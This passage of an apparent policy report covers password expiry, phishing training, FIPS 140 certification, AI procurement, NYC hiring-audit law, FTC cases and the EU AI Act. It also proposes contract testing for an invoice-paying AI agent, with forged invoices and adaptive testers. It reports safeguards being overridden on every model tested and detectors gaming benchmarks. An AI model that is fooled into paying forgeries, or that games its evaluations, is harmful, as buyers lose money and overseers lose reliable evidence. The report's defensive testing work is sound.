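CESG, then the British government's authority on information security, advised against forced password expiry in 2015. It accepted that changing a stolen password was an obvious remedy, but argued that the usual case for expiry ignored the burden on users. NIST rewrote its own guidance in June 2017, largely along the same lines, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London. Under the new text, organisations should not require periodic changes, but must require a change when there is evidence that somebody has stolen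 the password. In 2025 NIST changed "should not" to "shall not", which made the advice a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the guidance.

In May 2019, UNC extended its main password expiry period from 91 days to one year. Everett (2019), the university security architect who announced the change, cited both NIST and UNC's own computer scientists. Zhang and colleagues had thanked Everett nine years earlier for helping them get their data.

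| Date | Event | Time since the UNC study |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Zhang and colleagues publish their results | – |
| January 2013 | A UNC committee discusses yearly changes | 2 years 3 months |
| 2015 | CESG advises against forced expiry | About 5 years |
| June 2017 | NIST says organisations should not require it | 6 years 8 months |
| May 2019 | UNC moves from 91 days to one year | 8 years 7 months |
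| 2025 | NIST says organisations shall not require it | About 15 years |

Part of this delay was reasonable. One study of one university is weak evidence for changing a worldwide rule, and NIST acted within two years of Chiasson and van Oorschot's calculation. The later delays are harder to defend, and some organisations even moved the other way. In late 2016, a contributor to *password length and required reset* (2016), a mailing-list discussion among university security staff, said they had recently put all staff on a 90-day password reset cycle.

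### Who still requires it

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *University login, password changes coming March 24* (2019) announced the end of password expiry dates. Other universities have kept them. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Passwords, Pass-phrases, and Other Authentication Methods Standard* requires a password change every year, or every 91 days on older systems that can't meet its newer rules. UNC Charlotte's *Standard for Account Passwords* sets a default expiry period of 365 days. The University of La Verne's *Password Policy* (2024) calls for automatic expiry wherever possible.

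Companies that handle payment cards have to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Version 4.0.1 still includes a 90-day limit on passwords, but the rule is much narrower than the one it replaced. It applies only where a password is the sole check on a user's identity, and a company can avoid it by continuously assessing the risk to each account.

Audits help explain why the older rule lasted. When Microsoft dropped expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, it said that auditors were marking down organisations that departed from its expiry period, even those with better protections. A security manager who removed expiry might therefore have to explain an audit finding, while one who kept it would only face complaints.

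Before UNC relaxed its password expiry policy, it assessed its risks and adopted safer login technology. Its new password page estimates how many guesses a password would withstand, rejects passwords that have appeared in known breaches and requires each new password to differ significantly from the last. A university that had taken none of these steps would have had more reason to keep expiry.

The best argument for expiry is that it limits the life of a stolen password. A password stolen at a random point in a 90-day cycle will work for another 45 days on average, compared with about six months in a yearly cycle. Zhang and colleagues quote a defender of expiry who concedes that expiry doesn't help against a thief who does all the damage immediately. It could help against one who wants to read somebody's email for a year. UNC's old system also suspended any account whose owner didn't change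 the password, which closed abandoned accounts.

These benefits take time to obtain. If 30,000 people spend five minutes on each of four password changes a year, that adds up to 10,000 hours a year. To judge whether that is worthwhile, an organisation would need to know how many thieves wait for weeks before using a stolen password, and how many of them can't guess its replacement. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, often prevents a thief from logging in with only a stolen password, even on the first day, although some phishing sites steal the code too.

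### Testing phishing training

Everett called phishing the greatest threat to UNC's passwords. NIST notes that phishing works as well on long passwords as on simple ones. Employers usually respond by training staff. Many require a yearly security course and send out fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link in one sees a short lesson, known as embedded training.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, they sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of embedded training or none. On average, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group.

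The wording of the email affected clicks far more than the training did. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The training had little chance to work, since most people spent a minute or less on it.

Employees who had recently taken the yearly course did no better than those who had taken it long before. This comparison wasn't randomised and can't show how people would behave if they had never taken the course. It does suggest that any benefit either doesn't fade during the year or was small to begin with.

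In an earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Embedded training didn't make them more resistant to phishing, and it may have made some more likely to click, perhaps because they felt protected.

Other studies have found larger benefits. In *School of Phish* (2009), Kumaraguru and colleagues tested embedded training in a study of 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University, and trained participants still did better than untrained ones after 28 days. Ho and colleagues found that employees who completed interactive lessons were about 19% less likely to fail later. But people who voluntarily finish a lesson may have been more careful to start with, so the lesson may not explain the whole difference.

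KnowBe4, which sells training, reported in 2025 that the share of its customers' staff who failed a phishing test fell from about 33% to about 4% after a year of training. It did not compare them with an untrained group. Staff at UC San Diego Health failed the vacation email far more often than the Outlook email, so their employer could get a similar fall without any training by sending the vacation email first and the Outlook email last.

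### Why the training continues

American health-privacy rules require hospitals to run a security training programme for their whole workforce, so UC San Diego Health couldn't drop its own. PCI DSS requires training at least once a year. Since 31 March 2025, about three years after Lain and colleagues published their results, that training has had to cover phishing.

These rules let employers choose better training than the kind in the trials. But an employer can prove compliance by showing that 98% of staff finished the course, even if they click on phishing links as often as before. Ho and colleagues recommend alternatives such as password managers that don't fill in a password on the wrong website, but no such record exists for these unless another rule requires one.

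Defenders of embedded training can fairly reply that it takes little time. If 10% of 19,500 employees would click on a phishing email, lowering that rate by 1.7 percentage points would prevent about 330 of 1,950 clicks. This could be worth a minute of each person's time, although the remaining 1,620 clicks would still give an attacker many opportunities.

They can also argue that clicks are the wrong measure, since training may teach people to report suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that employee reports were a practical way to detect new phishing campaigns. If 5% of the 500 people who receive an email report it, the security team gets 25 warnings, and one early warning may be enough for the team to delete the email from everyone else's inbox. An employer could test whether training improves reporting by training a random half of its staff and comparing how quickly each half sends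 the first report.

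## Buyers who demand test results

Employers kept using phishing training despite its poor results, partly because they had to prove only that staff had taken it. A large buyer can insist on better evidence. For more than 20 years, for example, US agencies have had to protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules that accredited laboratories have tested.

### How a cryptographic module gets its certificate

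A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and manages the keys, such as a chip in a smart card or a software library in a web browser. The federal standard for these modules is FIPS 140, now in its third version. NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian government.

The vendor first hires an accredited laboratory. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of gathering evidence: reviewing the vendor's documents, inspecting the source code and running the module. Separate tests check that the module carries out each encryption algorithm correctly. The laboratory then sends its report to NIST and pays a fee. Reviewers start on the report when they become available, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, and they may have to wait for answers from the laboratory or the vendor.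 If the module meets the standard, the vendor gets a certificate for that version.

In October 2002, the programme's director said that the laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules submitted for testing, in areas such as random number generation and key management. They had also found flaws in 88 of 332 algorithms, or about 27%, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). By 2011 the share of modules with flaws had risen to 61%. NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* concluded that without the programme, the government would have had a less than even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. NIST reported that the share of algorithms with flaws had fallen to 8%.

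These figures may overstate the benefit. They don't separate serious flaws from minor ones or measure how many break-ins the corrections prevented, and a vendor that expects a laboratory to check its module may do less checking itself. But outsiders ran these products, and vendors corrected the flaws before receiving a certificate, which no coverage mapping has achieved for an AI agent.

### Queues and old versions

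The testing is slow and expensive. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a FIPS 140-3 certification can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. Lawlor (2025), in slides from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in late September 2025, but only seven certificates issued in August and September. At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken more than five years. Lawlor estimated that the programme had about 15 staff.

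NIST has tried several ways to shorten the wait. In 2024 it allowed provisional validation for modules already in the queue, as Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* explains. *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024), from the laboratory atsec, points out that these interim certificates last only two years and give less assurance, because reviewers examine the modules less rigorously. By October 2025 the programme was planning narrower reviews for simpler modules and hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026. There was still a queue in late May, when Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, described a module from the vendor SafeLogic as newly in it. Archer also credited the programme with working on the backlog.

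A certificate also applies only to a particular version. Security agencies advise installing patches promptly, but a patch can invalidate the certificate by changing the module or the system it runs on. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, from NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, calls this a dilemma for federal users. An agency may have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version without a certificate. The problem would be worse for AI agents. If a supplier changes its model every few months, a two-year process would mostly certify agents that are no longer sold.

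### A suspect algorithm that passed

The algorithm Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers for making secret keys. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, one to determine its output and the other to determine its next internal state. Anyone who knew a secret number linking the two points could work out the internal state from a small amount of output, then predict every number that followed. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, noted that NIST's standard supplied the points without explaining where they came from.

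Testing laboratories had no reason to reject a module that used these points, because it followed the standard exactly. The rules may even have discouraged vendors from picking their own points, which was the safer choice. The standard allowed this, but according to Wikipedia's *Dual EC DRBG*, a vendor could get FIPS 140-2 validation only with the original points.

In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA might hold the secret number. NIST immediately advised against using the algorithm, and NIST (2014) announced the algorithm's removal from the draft guidance the following April. The security company McAfee told CERT/CC that it used affected RSA software libraries that had FIPS 140-2 certificates.

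The programme did help with the clean-up. NIST had a public list of the modules that contained the algorithm, so it could tell agencies what to look for and which vendors to ask. Most of those modules also had another generator, so some customers could switch by changing a setting. Buyers of SOC 2 reports have no public list like NIST's.

A contract for an agent is dangerous if it specifies how a control should work but not what harm the control should prevent. A laboratory could confirm that a payment agent requests approval above €5,000, as a future standard might require, and the agent could still pay a forged bill for €4,900.

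### What governments ask of AI vendors

In December 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies what to request when they buy a language model. The memorandum, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, implements a presidential order that models bought by the government should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to report bad outputs. A model card often includes benchmark scores and a list of risks and mitigations.

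Agencies may ask for more if they think they need it, including the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests. They should also make the relevant requirements a condition of payment in the contract, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This is a workable way to demand test results and enforce the demand, but the tests cover only bias and accuracy. A vendor could supply everything listed in the memorandum without revealing how often its agent obeys a hidden instruction.

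A footnote in the memorandum says agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features, which is weaker than requiring new tests.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, has proposed a standard clause for AI. The first draft, in March 2026, covered AI capabilities in general. It included requirements on change management and performance standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Contractors had two weeks to comment. After strong objections from industry, the GSA published a revised version on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The revised clause applies to language models that process government data, and it was still a proposal in August.

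PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracts, summarizes the main requirements of the revised clause. The government owns its data, and the vendor may not train models on it, must report incidents within 72 hours, and must limit the risk of foreign control. These are reasonable protections for data, but none of them requires evidence that an agent's controls reduce harm. The budget office's memorandum doesn't require such evidence either.

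The European Union's model contract clauses for public buyers come closer to demanding test results. They are voluntary, but the version for high-risk AI requires the supplier to test before delivery whether its risk-management measures are effective for the system's intended purpose. This requirement for evidence of effectiveness would cover the controls on a high-risk agent. However, an agent that pays invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk, and the clauses leave the number of trials and the pass mark to the buyer and supplier.

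### A requirement for the invoice agent

The invoice company, now renting its agent from a supplier, could write its own requirement.

| Term | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its controls on, the agent pays fewer than 1% of forged invoices and holds up fewer than 2% of genuine ones |
| Harm | Money reaches the wrong account, according to the test bank's ledger |
| Test set | 299 different forgeries and 1,000 genuine invoices, none of which the supplier has seen |
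| Tester | A laboratory that the buyer chooses and that has no stake in the result |
| Adaptive part | Two testers know the rules, filter and payment limits, and spend ten working days trying to steal money |
| Limits | The agent pays none of the 299 forgeries and holds at most 12 of the 1,000 genuine invoices. The supplier fixes any theft found in the adaptive part, and the testers try again |
| Disclosure | The buyer sees every failure, every abandoned or repeated test, and the number of attempts |
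| Retesting | The laboratory tests again after a change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or filter, and at least every six months |

The contract defines the harm as lost money because nobody can yet promise that a model will never be fooled. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it could still override the safeguards of every model it had tested, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Under the contract's definition, an agent that is fooled but can't pay an unknown account would still pass.

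An invoice that the agent refers to a clerk counts as held. If the invoice is forged, the result depends on what the clerk does, so the supplier gets no credit for a referral that ends in payment. The buyer should pay the laboratory directly, given what happened in Gujarat when plants paid their own auditors.

The retesting term matters most when the model changes. Models given the same purchasing rule have complied at very different rates, so a buyer can't predict much about a new model from the old one's results. The supplier may not control when the model changes, since it probably rents the model from another company. The contract should require the supplier to use a fixed version of the model, or at least to give notice before the version changes.

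The contract could avoid the patching dilemma in FIPS 140 by letting the supplier install an urgent fix immediately. Until the new version passes testing, the agent would pay only bills below €500 on its own and send the rest to a clerk. Small changes could first be checked by automatically rerunning old test cases, which would catch the worst mistakes within hours.

### How many trials are enough

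If the agent pays a fraction p of forgeries, the chance that it pays none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The buyer wants an agent that pays 1% or more of forgeries to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, and 299 is the smallest number of trials that meets this requirement.

- For a limit of 1%, 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below it, so the test needs 299 trials without a failure.
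- For a limit of 0.1%, 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just below 0.05, so the test needs 2,995.

By the same formula, Microsoft's 45 clean results supported a limit of only 6.4%.

The stricter limit isn't always worth the expense. With 10 forgeries a month averaging €8,000, the company would lose an average of at most €800 a month at a 1% failure rate and €80 at 0.1%. If each test forgery costs €20 to write and check, the extra 2,696 trials cost about €54,000, and the €720 monthly difference would take more than six years to cover that. A bank that receives 1,000 forgeries a month would recover the cost in less than a month.

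A good supplier can also fail a zero-failure test. An agent that pays 1 forgery in 1,000 is ten times better than the contract requires, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The buyer could instead run 473 trials and allow one failure. This supports the same 1% limit, and the good agent would fail the test only about 8% of the time.

The buyer and supplier have to agree on the number of trials before testing starts. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If the supplier can run the test ten times and report only the best result, that chance rises to about 40%. The contract therefore requires the supplier to disclose abandoned and repeated tests.

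### Why these numbers don't hold against an adaptive opponent

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the test forgeries are a random sample of those the company will receive. If the laboratory makes its 299 forgeries from ten templates, the trials are not independent. In the worst case, the agent treats all forgeries from one template alike, so the test amounts to ten trials, and ten clean trials support a limit of only 26%.

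A fraudster breaks the second assumption on purpose. Suppose the agent falls for one invoice layout, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the laboratory's forgeries. The agent has a 74% chance of passing the 299-trial test. A fraudster who discovers that layout will use it for every forgery, and the agent will pay every time. The test result would still be correct for the laboratory's mix of forgeries, but the company would no longer be receiving a similar mix.

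Running 2,995 trials makes the laboratory more likely to find the layout by chance, but it doesn't measure the failure rate against someone who is searching for it. Counting the adaptive testers' attempts doesn't measure that rate either, because each attempt depends on what they learned from the last. It makes more sense to count testers. If five independent teams all fail to steal any money, the share of similar teams that would succeed could still be as high as 45%.

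The laboratory should therefore report the adaptive part as an amount of effort. For example, it might write that two experienced testers who knew the rules made 1,400 attempts in ten days and moved no money. If such testers cost €1,000 a day each, a fraudster would need more than about €20,000 of skilled work. That is a poor investment for a single €8,000 theft, but a good one if the same trick works on a hundred of the supplier's customers. A low payment limit helps because it reduces the value of each theft.

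The effort an attack takes can also fall quickly. AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network. In results published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs the first time the model was tested on it, though the model's safeguards were off and the network had a setup error (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The invoice agent's test result could go out of date in the same way even if the supplier changed nothing, which is the reason to test again every six months.

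### Objections from suppliers

Suppliers will object to the cost. At the prices assumed here, the forgeries would cost about €6,000 and the adaptive part €20,000, not counting the genuine invoices or the laboratory's overheads. A single small customer might reasonably decline to pay €26,000. But 50 customers of the same supplier could share one test for €520 each, if they all use the agent with the same tools and settings. Vendors can spread the cost of FIPS 140 validation in a similar way, by building one validated module into hundreds of products.

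Bad agents can also be rejected after few trials. Under the zero-failure rule, the laboratory can stop the first time the agent pays a forgery, and an agent that pays 10% of forgeries has a 95% chance of failing within 29 trials. AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. In a contract test, though, the parties must fix the stopping rule in advance, because a supplier that could stop whenever its score looked good would pass too often.

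The effect on small vendors is a more serious concern. A large company can absorb a $200,000 certification and a two-year wait, while a start-up may run out of money before it is allowed to sell anything. PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, has already asked the GSA to phase in AI rules and lighten compliance duties, and has called some of the obligations on developers of open-weight models unworkable.

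Buyers can reduce this burden by requiring fewer trials when less is at stake. For an agent that can only spend a few hundred euros a month, a 5% limit on the failure rate might be enough, which takes 59 trials without a failure. Buyers can also accept a laboratory's report directly and have another laboratory repeat a random sample of tests, which would avoid a central queue. If the buyer pays, a test might even help a small vendor, because a good result helps an unknown company compete with a famous brand. Some small vendors would still lose sales while they waited for a test, so it is fair for them to ask for a phased timetable.

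Suppliers may also want to keep their designs secret. Showing the details only to the laboratory would remove much of this objection. FIPS 140 laboratories inspect source code without publishing it, and the budget office's memorandum advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can. The GSA's revised clause exempts trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The invoice contract could likewise let the testers see the rules and filter under a confidentiality agreement.

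Secrecy about failures is harder to resolve. If the laboratory published a working forgery, fraudsters would copy it before the supplier had a fix. The buyer could receive the failure counts and a general description immediately, and the forged invoice itself after the supplier had fixed the problem. A supplier that also wants to keep the counts secret is asking the buyer to accept a risk of unknown size.

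The last objection is that suppliers will train to the test, and this does happen. The detector PIGuard did very well on a benchmark whose examples appeared in its training data, but caught almost nothing on another. The laboratory would have to write new forgeries for every test and keep them private. It should also retire any forgery it shows to the supplier, because once the supplier has fixed the agent against it, that forgery is useless for the next test.

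Training to a test can still improve a product. The fall in flawed algorithms from 27% to 8% may have happened partly because vendors learned what the FIPS laboratories would check. That would be a real improvement, because an encryption algorithm has a correct output and the tests check for it. A supplier that trained its invoice agent on thousands of varied forgeries would probably make it safer too. The training would be gaming the test only if the agent learned something peculiar to the laboratory's forgeries, such as a font the laboratory often used, and the adaptive testers would have a good chance of noticing.

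## Regulators who demand evidence

If the invoice company refuses to rent an agent that comes without test results, the supplier can still sell it to everyone else. A regulator can demand evidence from every seller. Regulators have tried this with prescription drugs and, much later, with hiring software and advertising claims about AI products. The European Union plans to do it for high-risk AI.

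### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

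An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. This is the rate at which the tool selects members of that group, divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

This is a more demanding kind of evidence than a SOC 2 auditor collects, because it measures what the tool does to people. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, and it lets an employer keep using a tool that scores 0.5 if the employer publishes the figure. The theory was that candidates would avoid employers with biased tools, so employers would want better ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also left auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what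 evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

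### How employers decided whether the law applied

Those numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted report may not use hiring software. It may also have sent its notices by email, put the report somewhere the students didn't look, or never heard of the law.

The law's scope is the biggest uncertainty. DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and the one that says its recruiters give more weight to interviews would be exempt. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion".

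Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer published an audit, but with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

An employer whose audit showed bad results also had good reason not to publish them. Not publishing could cost up to $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, if the city noticed, but a low ratio in a published report could become evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost far more.

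The published audits largely fit those incentives. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools, and possibly most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

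Selective posting could easily produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools score below 0.8. If all 50 employers with better scores publish their audits and only 5 of the others do, 91% of the 55 published audits will show a score of at least 0.8.

### What the comptroller found

DCWP relied mostly on complaints, although rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises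 Improvements*, a post from a firm that advises companies on such audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. The department didn't use its formal workbook for these checks or ask the city's technology office for help, though both were available. All 32 companies came from outside researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the checks couldn't identify employers that hadn't published one.

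DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The department probably would have missed any such evidence, given how its hotline and reviews had performed. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

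The city may now enforce its rules more strictly. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Employers can skip bias testing altogether, but the law lets courts consider an employer's testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, whereas New York's law gave those with bad results a reason to hide them.

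### Proof behind advertising claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand evidence without an AI law. American law already bans deceptive advertising and requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC can therefore ask whether a company can support the claims it chose to make, without deciding which products are good.

Two FTC settlements show how this works for AI products. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, and Evolv sells security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The evidence in the table comes from the FTC's complaints, which the companies settled before trial.

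| | Workado | Evolv |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector is 98% accurate | The scanners detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors |
| Evidence the FTC cited | 53% accuracy on general text in independent testing | Missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student, and alarms for laptops, binders and water bottles |
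| Order | No claims about effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, which the company must keep | No misrepresentations about detection, false alarms or test results, and a right for some schools to cancel |

Workado's detector was close to useless on ordinary text, since its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while telling customers that it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The detector PIGuard had a similar problem when Liu moved it from one benchmark to another. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes Workado's claim as false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time the representation was made", so a company can't wait for a complaint before testing what it advertises.

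In the other case, the FTC said that officials at the school where the stabbing took place raised the scanners' sensitivity afterwards. The false-alarm rate then reached 50%. If that means half of the people entering set off false alarms, a school with 1,000 students would have to search 500 of them every morning. Evolv later advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

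The order against Evolv came in November 2024, two years after the stabbing. By then its scanners were in more than 800 schools. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's schools had signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract that year, while the FTC was still investigating. The order let only certain schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel their contracts. In *Concurring Dissenting Statement Regarding Evolv*, Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but objected even to that remedy.

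Most schools kept the scanners. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* mentions high customer satisfaction and successful detections. The detections are some evidence that the scanners work. Satisfaction is weaker evidence, because a school where nobody brings a weapon would have no complaints about a scanner that misses weapons.

The FTC has kept this policy through a change of administration. It approved the Evolv action 5–0 under a Democratic majority and the final Workado order 3–0 when only Republicans were left on the commission. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues* dates the Workado vote to 28 August 2025. In December 2025 the commission withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool, but that case concerned fake reviews, not accuracy claims. A vendor should therefore still expect to need evidence for a number in an advertisement. How much evidence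 is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards are still developing and that companies will probably need information about how they trained and tested the model.

For agent controls, the main weakness of this approach is that vendors can avoid specific claims. A vendor that advertises a guardrail as blocking 97% of attacks needs a test to support the figure, but one that says its product "addresses" a risk on OWASP's list has claimed very little that a test could contradict. The FTC can also challenge what an advertisement implies, but it then has to establish how buyers understood it. Stricter enforcement might even lead vendors to map their products to lists of risks instead of publishing numbers.

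### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these into detailed technical standards. When the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers until somebody shows otherwise. A company may comply in its own way instead, but it then has to show that its system meets the requirements without the help of that presumption.

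Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act. If the standard on human oversight requires a written procedure and trained reviewers, a company that has both is presumed to meet the Act's oversight requirements. A regulator who suspects that the reviewers approve every ranking would have to prove that the oversight doesn't meet them. Most providers of high-risk systems like this one will assess their own conformity, without an outside auditor, so the content of the standards matters a great deal.

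The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by the end of April 2025, and the duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies worried about that date because they didn't have enough standards and technical guidance. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU's legislators reached a deal in May 2026.

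The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. As the law stands in December 2026, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education. From 2 August 2028, they also apply to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

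Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the postponement was meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. This is fair to companies that would otherwise have had to guess, and perhaps redo the work later. But the delay also applies to duties that don't depend on a standard. For example, the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. The company with the hiring agent doesn't have to do this for another year, although it could do it now.

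The standards probably won't require proof that controls work. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was prEN 18286. It covers quality management and deals mainly with procedures, such as who is responsible for what, how the company plans its tests and which records it keeps. Following it produces conformity evidence, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does.

Other planned standards deal with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which are easier to measure. But the Act gives no figures for these and leaves the provider to choose the thresholds. A standard that stays close to the Act will probably require a provider to measure something and document the result, but not to show that reviewers catch more bad rankings than the agent alone would. Two providers with very different failure rates could then receive the same presumption of conformity.

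### Drugs that were already on sale

Frameworks and controls for agents are already in use, so the closest precedent may be a review of products that regulators had allowed onto the market without proof that they worked. Under a 1938 law, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress also required substantial evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. This requirement covered both new drugs and those the FDA had approved since 1938.

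The FDA couldn't evaluate thousands of old drugs by itself, so it hired the National Academy of Sciences. Thirty panels of six experts worked from June 1966 to June 1969. They reviewed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, relying on companies' submissions, the agency's files and the medical literature. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

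The agency then acted on the panels' findings by analysing further data, designing trials where necessary and fighting companies in court. The Supreme Court upheld its streamlined procedure for removing drugs, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. By 1984, 22 years after the law passed, the FDA had completed 98% of the work and judged about a third of the drugs, more than 1,000 formulations, ineffective. Companies could no longer sell these drugs or their unapproved copies.

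The other two-thirds worked for at least one use. If Congress had banned every unproven drug in 1962, it would have removed about two effective drugs for every ineffective one. The FDA avoided this by leaving drugs on sale during the review, but that rewarded companies for prolonging the review.

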